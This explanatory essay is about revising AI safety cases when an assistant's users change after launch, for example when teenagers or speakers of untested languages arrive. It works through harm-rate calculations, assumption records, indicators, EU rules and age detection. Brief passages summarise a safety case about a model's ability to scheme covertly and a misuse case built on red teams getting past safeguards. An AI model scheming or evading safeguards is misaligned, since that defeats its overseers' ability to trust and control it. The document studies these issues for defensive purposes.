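# Reassessing AI safety cases when the user population shifts after launch

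## What a safety case is and what it assumes about users

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, offshore platforms and military aircraft for decades, and in the last few years AI companies and government institutes have begun to adapt them to AI systems. For an assistant open to anyone with an account, much of the setting consists of its users, including their age, state of mind, country, language and what they want from the assistant. The mix of users changes after launch. As teenagers, people in distress or speakers of an untested language start using the assistant, the developer's original assessment may no longer fit the people who use it.

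No settled procedure exists for what the developer should do next, and few developers publish formal safety cases for harms to ordinary users. Much of the evidence therefore comes from documents that serve part of the same purpose: system cards (a developer's published reports on a model's tests, risks and safeguards), risk assessments and filings with regulators.

### The parts of a safety case

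*How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues for the UK's AI Security Institute, lists at least three parts of a safety case: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. Safety engineers add context and assumptions, which matter most for anything to do with users. The context sets the scope within which the claim holds, and an assumption is a statement that the author relies on and deliberately leaves unproved. Under the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), the rules from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club for drawing such arguments as diagrams, a claim can be true only in a specified context, and an assumption attached to a claim applies to the whole argument beneath it.

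Take an invented assistant with 10 million weekly users. One small piece of its safety case might run like this:

- Claim: the assistant does not encourage self-harm.
- Evidence: graders read 5,000 test conversations and found no encouragement in any of them.
- Argument: the test conversations resemble real ones, so a clean result in testing means a very low rate in use.
- Context: text chat in English, offered to adults.
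- User assumption: no more than 1% of users are under 18.

If a million teenagers then sign up, the evidence is still accurate, since the 5,000 test conversations still contain no failures. But it no longer shows that the system is safe in use, because teenagers may write about self-harm in ways those conversations never covered. The safety claim may still be true, and the gap in its support is easy to miss because no test has failed.

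Safety cases came out of heavy industry, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal start to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Before that, companies typically showed that a plant was safe by showing that they had followed a set of design rules. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach, and critics held that the rules gave companies too little reason to assess the safety of the whole system. A safety case puts the burden of proof on developers, and the system counts as unsafe until they make a convincing argument otherwise. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases are effective, although most practitioners believe they are, and some critics think they produce false assurance.

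### Where users enter the argument

Users matter to a safety case as soon as the developer lists hazards. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and whether something is a hazard depends on who encounters it. A meal plan with long fasts poses little danger to most adults but is dangerous for a fifteen-year-old with an eating disorder. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) regroups recorded AI harms by the life stage of the people harmed, on the grounds that sorting them by model behaviour leaves out human vulnerability. A developer who lists hazards with adults in mind may omit those that affect teenagers, and more testing will not add them to the list.

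The next elements are likelihood and severity, which together make up risk. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much a safety rating changes when only the user changes. They put everyday health and finance questions to three leading models of 2025: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in the two fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients at low, medium and high vulnerability. Another model then graded each answer on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once with a client's profile. The generic grade averaged about 5, "safe". The same answers scored about 3, "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable clients and 5 or 6 for clients at low vulnerability. The two-point drop is a rough figure, because the researchers had not validated the grading model against human experts and the grades rate advice,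 not observed injuries. But the drop for highly vulnerable clients appeared in all six combinations of model and topic.

Test prompts also reflect assumptions about the user. Kempermann and colleagues tried making prompts more realistic by adding one, three or five facts about the user to each question. In one version, they chose facts that professionals thought relevant to safe advice, and in the other, facts that regular chatbot users thought they would disclose. Neither version closed the gap. Graders need to know who is asking, because people leave out things that matter.

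Safeguards also depend on users. A crisis referral works if the person calls the number. A parental alert needs a parent who has linked an account, and a minimum age needs children who enter their true date of birth. A team that reviews flagged conversations can keep up only while it can read them as fast as they arrive. In the template that Buhl and colleagues sketch, whoever writes the safety case states these conditions as assumptions about how people will use the system and how well the safeguards will work.

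### Changes in mix, purpose and number

"Our users have changed" can mean that the mix of users is different, that the same users have taken up new purposes, or that there are more users. Only a change in the mix is strictly a population shift, but all three can undermine a safety case. Let *N* be the number of users, *s* the share that a group makes up, and *h* that group's harm rate, meaning harmful events per user per week. The overall harm rate is the sum of *s* × *h* over all groups, and the expected number of harmful events per week is *N* times that sum. A change in the mix changes *s*, new purposes change *h*, and growth changes *N*.

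The table applies this to the invented assistant, with invented harm rates per 100,000 users per week.

| Situation | Weekly users | Share under 18 | Adult harm rate | Under-18 harm rate | Overall harm rate | Expected events a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 10 million | 1% | 1 | 10 | 1.09 | 109 |
| Mix changes | 10 million | 12% | 1 | 10 | 2.08 | 208 |
| Adults adopt riskier purposes | 10 million | 1% | 2 | 10 | 2.08 | 208 |
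| Number doubles | 20 million | 1% | 1 | 10 | 1.09 | 218 |

A developer that counted only incidents would see them roughly double in each case and could not tell why. Dividing incidents by the number of users would identify pure growth, because the risk per person stays the same. To tell a change in the mix of users from a change in what they use the assistant for, the developer needs a separate harm rate for each group. The remedy depends on which change occurred, since protections for minors would do almost nothing for adults who have started asking the assistant whether to stop their medication.

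Even if the rate of harm holds steady, doubling the number of users doubles the number of people harmed, so a claim about total harm can fail. For instance, one example objective in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues limits the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths, and more users create more chances for such an event.

Developers plan some of these changes. A company that opens in a new country, lowers its minimum age or introduces a cheap plan chooses the date, so it can redo the assessment before the new users arrive. Other changes are unplanned, such as an app becoming popular in schools, and developers can detect them only through post-deployment monitoring (collecting evidence about use, users and harm after launch). Many real changes are partly planned. OpenAI planned the April 2026 release of its image tool, ChatGPT Images 2.0, but people in each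 country decided how much to use it. By August, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), multimedia had risen to 7.8% of messages worldwide and to more than one in ten in Brazil and Colombia.

### How the users of ChatGPT changed

There is an unusually detailed public record of how ChatGPT's user population has changed. In September 2025, OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard published *How People Use ChatGPT*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. OpenAI's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives the sample as 1.5 million conversations, at a time when the service had 700 million weekly users. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives it as 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and July 2025, all by logged-in adults on consumer plans. Software classified the messages,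 and no researcher read them. The economists inferred gender from first names, dropping ambiguous ones, and used the ages users had declared.

ChatGPT's user population changed substantially after its launch in late 2022. The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched* reported from the study that about 80% of users had typically masculine names in the first few months. Typically feminine names made up 37% of the names that the software could classify by January 2024, and 52% by July 2025. By May 2025, adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones, though the lowest-income countries could still make up a small share of users if they started from a small base. Adults aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of the messages from users who gave an age. This figure gives more weight to heavy users because it counts messages, whereas calculating a harm rate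 requires a count of people.

Users' purposes also changed. Work and non-work messages were about equal in number in June 2024, but by July 2025 about 73% of messages were unrelated to work. According to DeepLearning.AI's account, work messages more than tripled while non-work messages grew about eightfold, which is consistent with the 73% figure. We can't tell from the share of messages whether new users brought personal questions with them or established users began to ask them.

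OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular data series called Signals. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that people over 35 gained share in the first quarter of 2026, and that the balance of work and non-work use continued its earlier trend. By August, OpenAI counted more than a billion users, and the over-35s' share of messages in France and Czechia had risen by more than ten percentage points in a year. People who mainly write in a language other than English now make up over half of active adult users, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

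That June release also contains the closest thing to direct data on the same people over time. OpenAI followed a 0.1% sample of users with accounts opened since October 2025. Six months after signing up, they were sending 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first 28 days. The task count is cumulative, so the doubling exaggerates how much a typical week of use had changed. Still, it means that a developer could see new uses appear even if no users joined or left.

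The 2025 study covered only adults, and OpenAI (2026), in its February report on Signals, confirms that the series excludes anyone with a declared age under 18, along with users who have opted out of having their data used for training. The latest refresh, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), runs to September 2026 and still bases its age charts on self-reported age. So there is no published trend for the minors OpenAI knows about, and minors who gave an adult's date of birth are counted as adults. Estimating how many there are requires other methods, such as age prediction, which uses account data and behaviour to infer whether a user is probably under 18. The series also has no category for users in distress, who, like minors, are among the groups whose arrival would most worry anyone writing a safety case.

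### Catastrophic risk and the engineers' criticism

Public AI safety cases would not fill the gap, because most of them concern catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues restricted their 2024 paper to risks on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage because company safety frameworks had the same focus, though they noted that safety cases could address other risks. The type of risk affects how much anyone needs to know about users. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, describes one family of claims as capability-based, meaning that the system is safe because its abilities are limited. If a model cannot help anybody build a weapon, it hardly matters who asks. This argument does not work for self-harm or bad medical advice, because an assistant needs no rare ability to do damage and the harm depends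 almost entirely on the person reading.

Even a safety case about catastrophic risk needs some account of the model's users. Google DeepMind published one arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months reviewing it externally. The case applied to "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not establish which teams would use the model, for what purposes or under what oversight, or whether the phrase covered all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also wanted an explicit statement of what observed behaviour would invalidate the case. If it is this hard to specify the users when they are all employees, it will be harder to do so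 for a consumer product.

Feakins and colleagues, safety researchers at the University of York, argue more broadly that AI researchers justify safety cases by citing their record in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, but leave out much of what the method involves there. In those industries, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until they retire the system. AI safety cases mostly defend a single decision to deploy, based on tests that found nothing alarming. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, of which testing is only one part. They also object to the threshold of catastrophic harm. If a flaw in a model's goals counts only once it threatens billions of dollars or thousands of lives, the analysis leaves out psychological harm from a flattering chatbot.

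No direct reply seems to have appeared in print, but Buhl and colleagues had already answered part of the criticism. Their 2024 paper describes developers using a safety case for continuing risk management, and their template includes an expiry condition under which the developer must write a new case. The critics acknowledge that the paper discusses what happens after launch but find the discussion too brief. They have a point about users, because the expiry condition depends on how much more capable the model has become, and the entire user population could change without triggering it.

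But the engineers have not solved the problem either. Like the work it criticises, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* makes catastrophic impact the top-level concern in its worked example. A companion paper, *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025), concedes that general-purpose AI can exceed the context-specific bounds of established assurance methods. Those methods were developed for systems such as reactors and aircraft, which have a small number of trained operators, whereas an assistant open to anyone has no comparable boundary unless its developer writes one down.

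## Writing down assumptions about users before launch

A developer that writes down who it expects to use its assistant also needs a way to notice when it was wrong. "Most of our users are adults" is little help, because it doesn't specify how many teenagers would contradict it or who should count them. A safety case doesn't prove its assumptions, so they can go unchecked for years unless the developer decides in advance what would show them to be false.

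### The record

A workable record has six entries for each assumption: the assumption, the claims that depend on it, an indicator that tracks it, a limit for the indicator, the person responsible and the agreed response. The format borrows from the hazard log. Feakins and colleagues explain that safety engineers use this log to track the hazards they must reduce and to assign the work. The three rows below are for the invented assistant with 10 million weekly users, and their numbers and job titles are also invented.

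| Assumption | Claims that rest on it | Indicator | Limit | Person responsible | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minors make up a small share of weekly users (2% at launch) | The overall harm rate stays below 1.5 events per 100,000 weekly users; test conversations resemble real ones | Estimated share of weekly users under 18 | 5% | Head of youth safety | Within two months, apply teenage content limits to every account whose owner may be under 18, and repeat the self-harm tests with conversations typical of teenagers |
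| Few enough users are in crisis for reviewers to keep up | A trained reviewer reads every flagged conversation within 24 hours, apart from rare delays | Share of flagged conversations still unread after 24 hours | 2% in any week | Head of crisis response | Bring in reserve reviewers within two days; until they clear the backlog, show a crisis line to every flagged user |
| Almost all conversations are in English, the only language tested | The self-harm filter catches dangerous messages; crisis referrals give a number the user can call | Share of weekly conversations in the most common untested language | 1% | Head of international products | Run the self-harm tests in that language within 30 days; if the assistant fails, answer messages about self-harm in it with a translated referral only |

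The column of claims shows which parts of the safety case the developer must recheck when an assumption fails. If more than 1% of conversations are in Portuguese, the developer needs to check both the filter and the referral, but a claim about how quickly reviewers work may be unaffected.

An indicator does not have to count the group it concerns. The developer cannot reliably tell how many users are in crisis, so the second row tracks whether the reviewers are falling behind, which the developer can see. The backlog might grow for another reason, such as staff illness, but the claim about prompt review would still fail.

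Finding the assumptions is harder than filling in the columns. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, recommend looking for "defeaters", or reasons a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater suggests the claim is false, such as a real conversation in Portuguese in which the assistant encouraged self-harm. An undercutting defeater only gives a reason to doubt the claim, such as the discovery that every test was in English. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops at which officials and outside experts looked for defeaters in their templates. A developer could do the same with teachers, crisis counsellors and people from countries where it has no staff, since they may think of users the product team has never met.

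The person responsible needs the authority to spend money or restrict the product. Safety engineers call this person the risk owner. According to Feakins and colleagues, the risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk or put more resources into reducing it. Many AI companies have no such post, at least on paper. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Most of the policies used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development. These policies deal with catastrophic risk, and a company may do more than it writes down. Even so, the last column of the table should not list responses that somebody only "may consider".

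### Safety performance indicators

The practice of tying an indicator and a limit to a claim comes from work on self-driving vehicles. UL 4600, a standard from the American safety organisation UL, sets out what a safety case for a vehicle without a human driver must cover (*Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, third edition, 2023). The standard requires safety performance indicators. Philip Koopman and Aaron Kane (2021) define these in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* as measurements with a threshold, each attached to a claim in the safety case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is false and the safety case needs repair.

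Many figures on a company's dashboard are not indicators. Koopman and Kane give the example of a camera that misses 1% of what it should detect. Whether 1% is good enough depends on the vehicle's other sensors and where it drives, so the figure alone can't show whether the vehicle is safe. Likewise, "minors are 4% of our users" becomes an indicator only once the developer has decided what share is too high and which claim fails above it.

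A single bad event does not always cross a threshold. Koopman and Kane note that if a safety case allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres, a single incident may be the one it allowed for, and only the whole fleet's record can show whether there are too many. The developer of an assistant would investigate any serious injury, but would need figures across all users to judge a claim about the harm rate.

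Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, set out the reasoning that UL 4600 leaves implicit. Lagging indicators, such as crashes, count harm that has already happened. Leading indicators, such as unexpected fail-safe activations, warn of harm to come. UL 4600 does not let a developer rely on lagging indicators alone. All three indicators in the invented record are leading, and the developer would add the harm rate as a lagging indicator.

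Staying within a threshold does not show that a claim is true, because minors could remain 2% of users but begin to use the assistant in far more dangerous ways. Crossing a threshold does show that a claim is false, but only the claim that the indicator tests. If the share of minors passes 5%, the assumption about that share has failed, but the overall harm rate may still be acceptable for a while, which gives the developer time to act.

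Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose "meta-indicators", which check the other indicators. One of them tracks losses that occur while every lower-level indicator is within its limit. Suppose the harm rate in the invented record climbs while the share of minors, the backlog and the share of untested languages all look normal. The most likely explanation is that the developer left a group of users, or a purpose, out of the record. Ratiu and colleagues call their argument initial work, and its value for AI assistants is untested. But this check takes almost no extra work once the other indicators exist.

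*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* applies the same indicators to AI. One of its templates is for systems that keep changing, and its top claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe" after a given update. The developer supports this claim with a controlled update procedure, a comparison with the previous version, indicators that stay within "pre-declared acceptance bounds" and a record of who approved the change. The template also gives the scope of the claim a version number.

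The pattern lists only changes to the system, such as retraining and new tools. A developer that followed it exactly would have no reason to reassess the safety case if the model stayed the same and its users changed. The paper elsewhere allows a claim to name a user group, so the developer can fix this by giving its description of the users a date and a version number, as it does for the model, and treating a new description as an update.

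### Calculating the overall harm rate

The 5% limit for minors comes from the formula for the overall harm rate, *R*, in which *s* is again a group's share of users and *h* its harm rate:

*R* = sum over all groups of (*s* × *h*)

Suppose the invented assistant causes 1 harmful event a week per 100,000 adult users and 8 per 100,000 minors, and its safety case sets an overall limit of 1.5. With 2% minors at launch, *R* is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 8 = 1.14. If the share of minors rises to 12%, *R* is 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × 8 = 1.84, which exceeds the limit even though the rate of harm within each group hasn't changed.

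With two groups, the formula simplifies to *R* = 1 + *s* × (8 − 1), where *s* is the share of minors. The assistant reaches its limit of *R* = 1.5 when *s* is (1.5 − 1)/(8 − 1), or about 7.1%.

| Share of minors | Overall harm rate | Expected events a week | Of which to minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.14 | 114 | 16 |
| 5% | 1.35 | 135 | 40 |
| 7.1% | 1.50 | 150 | 57 |
| 12% | 1.84 | 184 | 96 |

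The limit in the record is 5% rather than 7.1% because the response takes time. If the share of minors rises by one percentage point a month, it will go from 5% to 7.1% in about two months, which is the time the record allows for the response. A product that spreads through schools in a single term would need a lower limit or a faster response. All of this depends on estimating the share of minors, which is difficult when users can enter any date of birth.

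### Why each group needs its own limit

In this example, the harm rate for minors is 8, well above 1.5, from the first day. The overall figure of 1.14 looks acceptable only because 98% of the users are adults. The average can improve while the rate for minors gets worse. If the developer halves the adult rate to 0.5 while the rate for minors doubles to 16, *R* falls from 1.14 to 0.81.

Safety researchers have had this argument about self-driving cars, whose makers often compare their total crash deaths with those of human drivers. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine a fleet that halves road deaths but kills only children getting on or off school buses. They doubt that the public would accept it, and they cite a 2020 report for the European Commission recommending that no category of road user face more harm, even if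 total harm falls. Their example is deliberately extreme, but harm from an AI assistant is quite likely to fall mainly on a few vulnerable groups.

Separate limits also make it possible to drop the assumption about how many users are minors. *R* is a weighted average of the group rates, so if every group's rate is below 1.5, *R* is too, whatever the mix of users. The invented developer would have to bring the rate for minors down from 8, keep minors out, or set a higher limit for them and justify in writing why they should bear more risk than adults.

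Small groups produce few events, so their weekly counts are noisy. At a rate of 1.5, the 200,000 minors on the assistant at launch would suffer about three harmful events a week. Roughly one week in twelve would have six or more by chance alone, at least twice the expected number. Combining twelve weeks of counts would remove most of the noise, but the developer might then learn of a real problem three months late.

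Carmakers face a worse version of the same problem. In the United States, about one person dies for every 74 million miles driven. When Koopman and Widen wrote, robotaxi companies claimed one to three million miles each, and they estimated that the companies might need a hundred times as many to draw conclusions about deaths. An assistant with millions of users produces data faster, but deaths and serious injuries will still be too rare in a small group to give early warning. So the developer needs both a harm-rate limit for each group and leading indicators such as the group's share of users.

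### Assumptions about would-be attackers

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public example of a safety case that depends on who the users are. It concerns users who want to do harm. In the example, a hypothetical developer has an assistant that could help an amateur cause large-scale damage without safeguards. The developer wants to show that the assistant adds no more than a set amount, *T*, to expected annual harm.

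The argument runs in stages. A red team, meaning people whom the developer pays to get past its safeguards, measures how much time that takes. Experts estimate how likely an attempt is to succeed after a given amount of work, both with and without the assistant, and how much time would-be attackers are willing to spend. The developer then combines these figures in what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. In simplified notation:

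added risk = *a* × *D* × (*P*₁ − *P*₀)

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful attempt, and *P*₁ and *P*₀ are the average chances of success with and without the assistant. Safeguards lower *P*₁ because an attacker who spends weeks getting past them has less time for the rest of the attempt.

The red team's results affect only *P*₁, but the added risk is also proportional to *a*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant raises each attempt's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points and that the developer will tolerate 0.02 additional successes a year. With 10 attempts a year, the expected number of additional successes is 0.01, and the claim holds. With 20 attempts, the expected number reaches the limit, even if the red team finds the safeguards as strong as before.

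The model assumes that the number of attempts per year, *a*, is fixed, which is in effect an assumption about users. The experts estimate *a* for the population they have in mind, but it could rise if the assistant becomes available in countries they did not consider, or if it leads people to make attempts they would not otherwise have made. The formula leaves out these additional attempts because it uses the same *a* with and without the assistant.

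Other parts of the case also depend on who the attackers are. The case covers only novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and it assumes that the red team is more competent on average than they are. More patient or more skilled attackers would undermine the argument even if their number did not rise.

Clymer and colleagues do plan for change after launch. In their example, the developer keeps red-teaming the assistant for as long as it is available, forecasts the risk a month ahead, and corrects the deployment within a month if the forecast approaches *T*. They chose the one-month deadline arbitrarily but tested it in a simulation where the safeguards suddenly stop working. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit, so a month was fast enough.

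But the continuous testing measures how hard the safeguards are to evade, so it would not detect a rise in the number of people trying to evade them. A developer that adopted this safety case would need another row in its record for *a*. One possible indicator is the number of accounts it bans each month for serious attempts at misuse. This count would miss attackers who avoid detection, but a sharp rise would still be a good reason to consult the experts again.

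### What the EU Code asks developers to state

European rules already require something close to such a record for the most capable models. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a developer that signs the Code to send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office by the time it puts a model on the market, although the Office may allow a short delay.

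Measure 7.2 requires the developer to justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and to list "the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification" would no longer hold. Measure 7.3 requires the developer to explain uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems. If one of the listed conditions occurs, the developer must update the report under Measure 7.6.

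Together these provisions cover much of the record: the assumption, the claim it supports and the circumstances in which it fails. They also address one of the engineers' main complaints about AI safety cases, because the developer must state before launch what would change its mind. However, the list of conditions is looser than the table above. The Code requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, but it doesn't require the conditions under Measure 7.2 to be measurable. "A substantial change in the user base" would arguably satisfy the text, even though nobody could say when it had happened.

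The chapter also applies only to systemic risks, which the experts who led the drafting describe as specific to the most advanced models. They wrote it with about 5 to 15 companies in mind. A developer could comply in full without mentioning how many of its users are 15 years old. It could also use the same format for ordinary harms, and it would already have staff who know how to fill it in.

### The objection that the limits are guesses

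Nobody knows the harm rate for minors before launch, so a critic could fairly call the 7.1% figure false precision. If the true rate for minors is 4 instead of 8, the assistant reaches its overall limit at 16.7% minors. If it is 16, the assistant reaches the limit at 3.3%, and the warning at the record's 5% entry would come too late. Errors in the adult rate also matter because there are so many adults. If that rate were 1.2 instead of 1, the assistant would reach the limit at 4.4% minors instead of 7.1%.

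Outside authorities offer little help with choosing the numbers. UL states that UL 4600 defines no pass/fail criteria for safety, so even makers of self-driving cars have to choose and defend their own. AI developers mostly avoid doing this, and all twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because their thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable definition. Clymer and colleagues call their formula "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none.

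A developer can make a limit less arbitrary by comparing the assistant with something people already accept, but this takes care. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes a government trial in which an AI model replaced one of two human reviewers of tenders. Two humans gave inconsistent assessments 3.0% of the time, while a human and the AI did so 2.8% of the time. The limit was 5%, so a human and an AI that were inconsistent 4% of the time would also have met it, despite being less consistent than two humans. The comparison also has to be like for like. Koopman and Widen warn against comparing a new automated car on empty streets in fine weather with the average driver in a twelve-year-old car. A developer that compared its teenage users with the general population would make the same mistake.

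The stronger argument for setting limits early is that the developer has more to lose by setting them later. Once a million teenagers are using the assistant, a strict limit means turning away customers, and it becomes tempting to call the current harm rate acceptable. Stelling and colleagues point out that an explicit tolerance makes any weakening of standards visible. They found that some companies had weakened the commitments in their policies without a clear justification. A developer that never wrote down a number could lower its standards without anyone noticing.

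Developers can also improve their guesses after launch. Ratiu and colleagues report that UL 4600 highly recommends comparing what leading indicators predicted with the harm that followed, and recalibrating. After six months, the invented developer would know far more about the harm rate for minors than it did at launch, and it could recalculate the 7.1%. To avoid loosening limits just because they are inconvenient, it could log every change with a date and a reason, as the EU Code requires for updated Model Reports. It could also require approval from someone outside the product team. The Code already recommends assigning risk monitoring to an executive who does not run research or product development.

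Limits can also be too cautious. Clymer and colleagues warn that very conservative estimates may "cry wolf" and burden companies for no reason, and staff may stop responding after several false alarms. This objection is much weaker for limits that don't depend on a guessed harm rate, as the one for minors does. The 24-hour limit on unread conversations follows from what the developer has promised, and the language limit follows from which languages it has tested. A developer unsure of its harm rates can rely more on these firmer limits at first, and set the uncertain ones low enough that the assistant would stay within its overall limit even if the true rate for minors were twice the estimate. For the invented assistant, that means replacing the 5% limit with one below 3.3%.

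## Detecting users under 18

The hypothetical developer has promised to act once minors pass 5% of its weekly users, so it needs to know when that happens. It can't count minors directly, but it can either judge accounts one at a time and add up the results, or estimate the share of minors without identifying any of them. An age check that works tolerably on individual accounts may still produce a bad count. If a check wrongly puts 5% of adults in a teen version, those adults are annoyed but can appeal. But if only 2% of users are minors, the same errors make the developer's count more than three times the true number.

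### Checks on individual accounts

The age a user gives at sign-up is the weakest evidence, since a child below the minimum age has a reason to enter a false one. The share of users who declare themselves minors is therefore only a lower bound, and it can fall while the real share rises. For example, if the developer announces stricter limits for teenagers, more of them will claim to be adults.

Many users also reveal their age in conversation. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) reports tests in which scripts posed as children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11 on ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Copilot and Perplexity in December 2025 and January 2026. After each message, the script asked the chatbot to guess the user's age. When the script had stated an age, a birthday or a school year, the chatbots correctly put the user under 13 in 93% of short chats and 99% of guesses in longer ones. They did so only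 19% of the time after a single hint, such as a favourite cartoon or a second-grade sum, and 42% of the time after six hints in a row. Hints were least effective for children close to 13. After six hints, the chatbots recognised the five-year-old as under 13 in 10 of 15 chats and the eleven-year-old in one.

In 720 chats with a supposed child, no chatbot blocked the user, although all five companies barred children under 13 (Google made an exception for accounts that a parent supervises). The scripts never logged in, so a system that relies on account history had no history to use. Still, the chatbots could often tell that the user was a child, but they took no action.

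US federal law gives companies a reason to avoid finding out which users are children. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act covers general-purpose services only once they have "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13, so a developer with a good detector takes on duties that a competitor with a weaker one avoids. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* calls the companies' behaviour "willful ignorance" and says that some state laws treat deliberately disregarding a user's age as knowledge of it.

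Behaviour and account signals, such as hours of activity, topics raised and account age, are harder to fake than a date of birth. But they pick out people who behave like typical teenagers, so a parent who helps with algebra every evening may look fifteen, and a seventeen-year-old who has a job and asks about tax may look like an adult. New accounts also have little behaviour to judge.

Developers can also get a user's age range from app stores, through tools built by Apple and Google. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* describes a related idea, a reusable age token. Users prove their age once on their own device, which then shares only an age range with each service, such as under 13 or over 18. However, an app-store signal may not reach a developer whose users open the assistant in a browser on a school laptop, and a child who borrows a parent's tablet will appear to be the parent.

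Estimating age from a face works for people without identity documents, but a face doesn't show exactly when someone turns 18. In 2024 tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the best program's estimates from visa photographs were off by about three years on average. An error of that size hardly matters for a twelve-year-old or a forty-year-old, but it makes a seventeen-year-old very hard to distinguish from a nineteen-year-old.

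Identity documents give the most reliable date of birth, provided they belong to the user who submits them. They also produce the least representative sample, because few people upload a passport to a chatbot unless they want something in return, and most of those who do are adults trying to remove a restriction. A developer that used documents to count users by age would conclude that it had almost no teenage users.

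### OpenAI's age prediction

OpenAI combines several of these methods. In August 2026, it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with parental controls and tighter content limits. Users who give an age between 13 and 17 at sign-up go straight into this version, as do users OpenAI's software estimates to be under 18 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

OpenAI began rolling out its age-prediction model in January 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the model's signals as account age, typical hours of activity, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about. OpenAI says it defaults to the safer version when it is unsure of someone's age or lacks information.

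OpenAI can move an account to the teen version of ChatGPT after months of treating it as an adult's, if a new prediction suggests that the owner may be under 18. The account stays active, and the owner gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. Owners who don't verify their age can normally keep using ChatGPT with the teen protections on, though OpenAI sends some users a separate notice that requires verification.

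Adults appeal through Persona, an outside identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, and deletes them within seven days. OpenAI receives neither, but it receives and stores a date of birth or an age estimate. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops running age prediction on the account. This is convenient for adults, but if a selfie check passes a seventeen-year-old by mistake, no later prediction will correct the error.

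Teenage users also become adults, and OpenAI is gradually starting to move accounts to the adult version automatically when it identifies their owners as 18 or older, according to its *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. Users who aren't moved automatically can still verify their age themselves.

OpenAI has given no error rates in any of these documents. The best-known figure comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report on the company's plans for erotic chat. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the Journal reported that the system had at times mistaken minors for adults in roughly 12% of cases, and that ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week. If the rate applied to all of them, the system would mistake about 12 million minors for adults. Keegan gives the same rate in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned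 “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. Neither account identifies who measured it or how.

The meaning of the 12% miss rate depends on which minors were tested. The model uses stated age as a signal, so teenagers who admit their age are easy to classify. If the test included them, the miss rate among teenagers who claim to be adults could be far higher than 12%. The 100 million figure is just as hard to interpret without a stated method, but it is large, at between a tenth and a seventh of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time.

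No published figure shows how often adults are mistaken for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were placed in the teen version, but complaints can't show how common the mistake is.

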